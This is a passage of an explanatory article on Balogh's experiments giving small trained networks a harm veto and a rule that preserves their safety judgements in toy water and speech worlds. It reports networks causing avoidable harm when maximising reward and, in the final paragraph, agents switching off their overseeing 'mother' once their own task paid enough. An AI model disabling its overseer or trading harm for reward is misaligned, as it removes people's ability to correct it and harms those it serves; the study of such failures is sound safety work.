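Balogh trained three networks on both worlds, then gave them an extra task that deliberately made their internal representations of harmful and harmless answers more alike. A protective rule accepted each change from this new training only if the network could still make every required judgement by a safe margin. Changes that failed were retried at a smaller size or rejected. In one run, the rule accepted 48 changes and rejected 72.

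The final test covered all 162 starting situations in which a request was waiting, with groups of two, three and four people. Each of the three networks ran every situation once, for a total of 486 episodes, and none caused avoidable harm. In the 270 speech-world episodes, the networks always answered without using the harmful word. In 54 water episodes, some harm was unavoidable because the water was poisoned and only one step remained, and the networks let the person go thirsty rather than poison them.

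Without the protective rule, two networks ended up forbidding every action in some situations, and the third allowed harmful speech. With no veto, a child that only maximised its reward caused avoidable harm in 144 of the 162 situations. A veto based only on immediate harm still allowed avoidable harm in 18 situations, and in all of them the child did its own task while the water was poisoned.

These results are less impressive than the number of episodes suggests. No episode lasted more than two actions, and Balogh had already checked the networks' judgements for all 27 types of choice in the water world and all 21 in the speech world, so perfect scores were mathematically expected. The useful result is that the networks kept these judgements while their internal workings changed and they improved at the extra task.

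An earlier test did not meet the criteria Balogh had fixed in advance. Two of the criteria were badly chosen, and one required harm to be lower than was possible in that world. But one of the five children also caused a lot of avoidable harm, because it had learned only the immediate scores. Without the veto, three of the five were still poisoning people late in the test even though their scores were correct, which is a simple mechanical version of knowing that something is wrong and doing it anyway.

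#### Outside the small world

Balogh's guarantees depend on people defining harm correctly, on the child knowing what its actions lead to, and on a complete list of the types of situation it will meet. New people can join the world without causing problems, but when Balogh let two people ask for water at once, or limited the amount of water, the old scores permitted some harmful choices. The protective rule also can't detect mistakes in the original judgements, so it would preserve them too.

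A language model would have to recognise someone's need from ordinary language and work out the consequences of helping. Balogh leaves open whether large models form the kind of internal description of a situation that the method requires. The experiments also don't test Hinton's main worry, because they raised the reward for the child's own task without making the child more intelligent than its mother.

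The guarantees also don't settle whether an AI would choose to keep its care, because they assume that the child can't alter the veto or the protective rule. Balogh did test what happens when a child can switch its mother off during its upbringing. When helping earned 3 points, switching her off became worthwhile once the child's own task earned more than about 3.7 points per step. When the task was worth 6 points, the children that lost their turn for making mistakes often switched her off.
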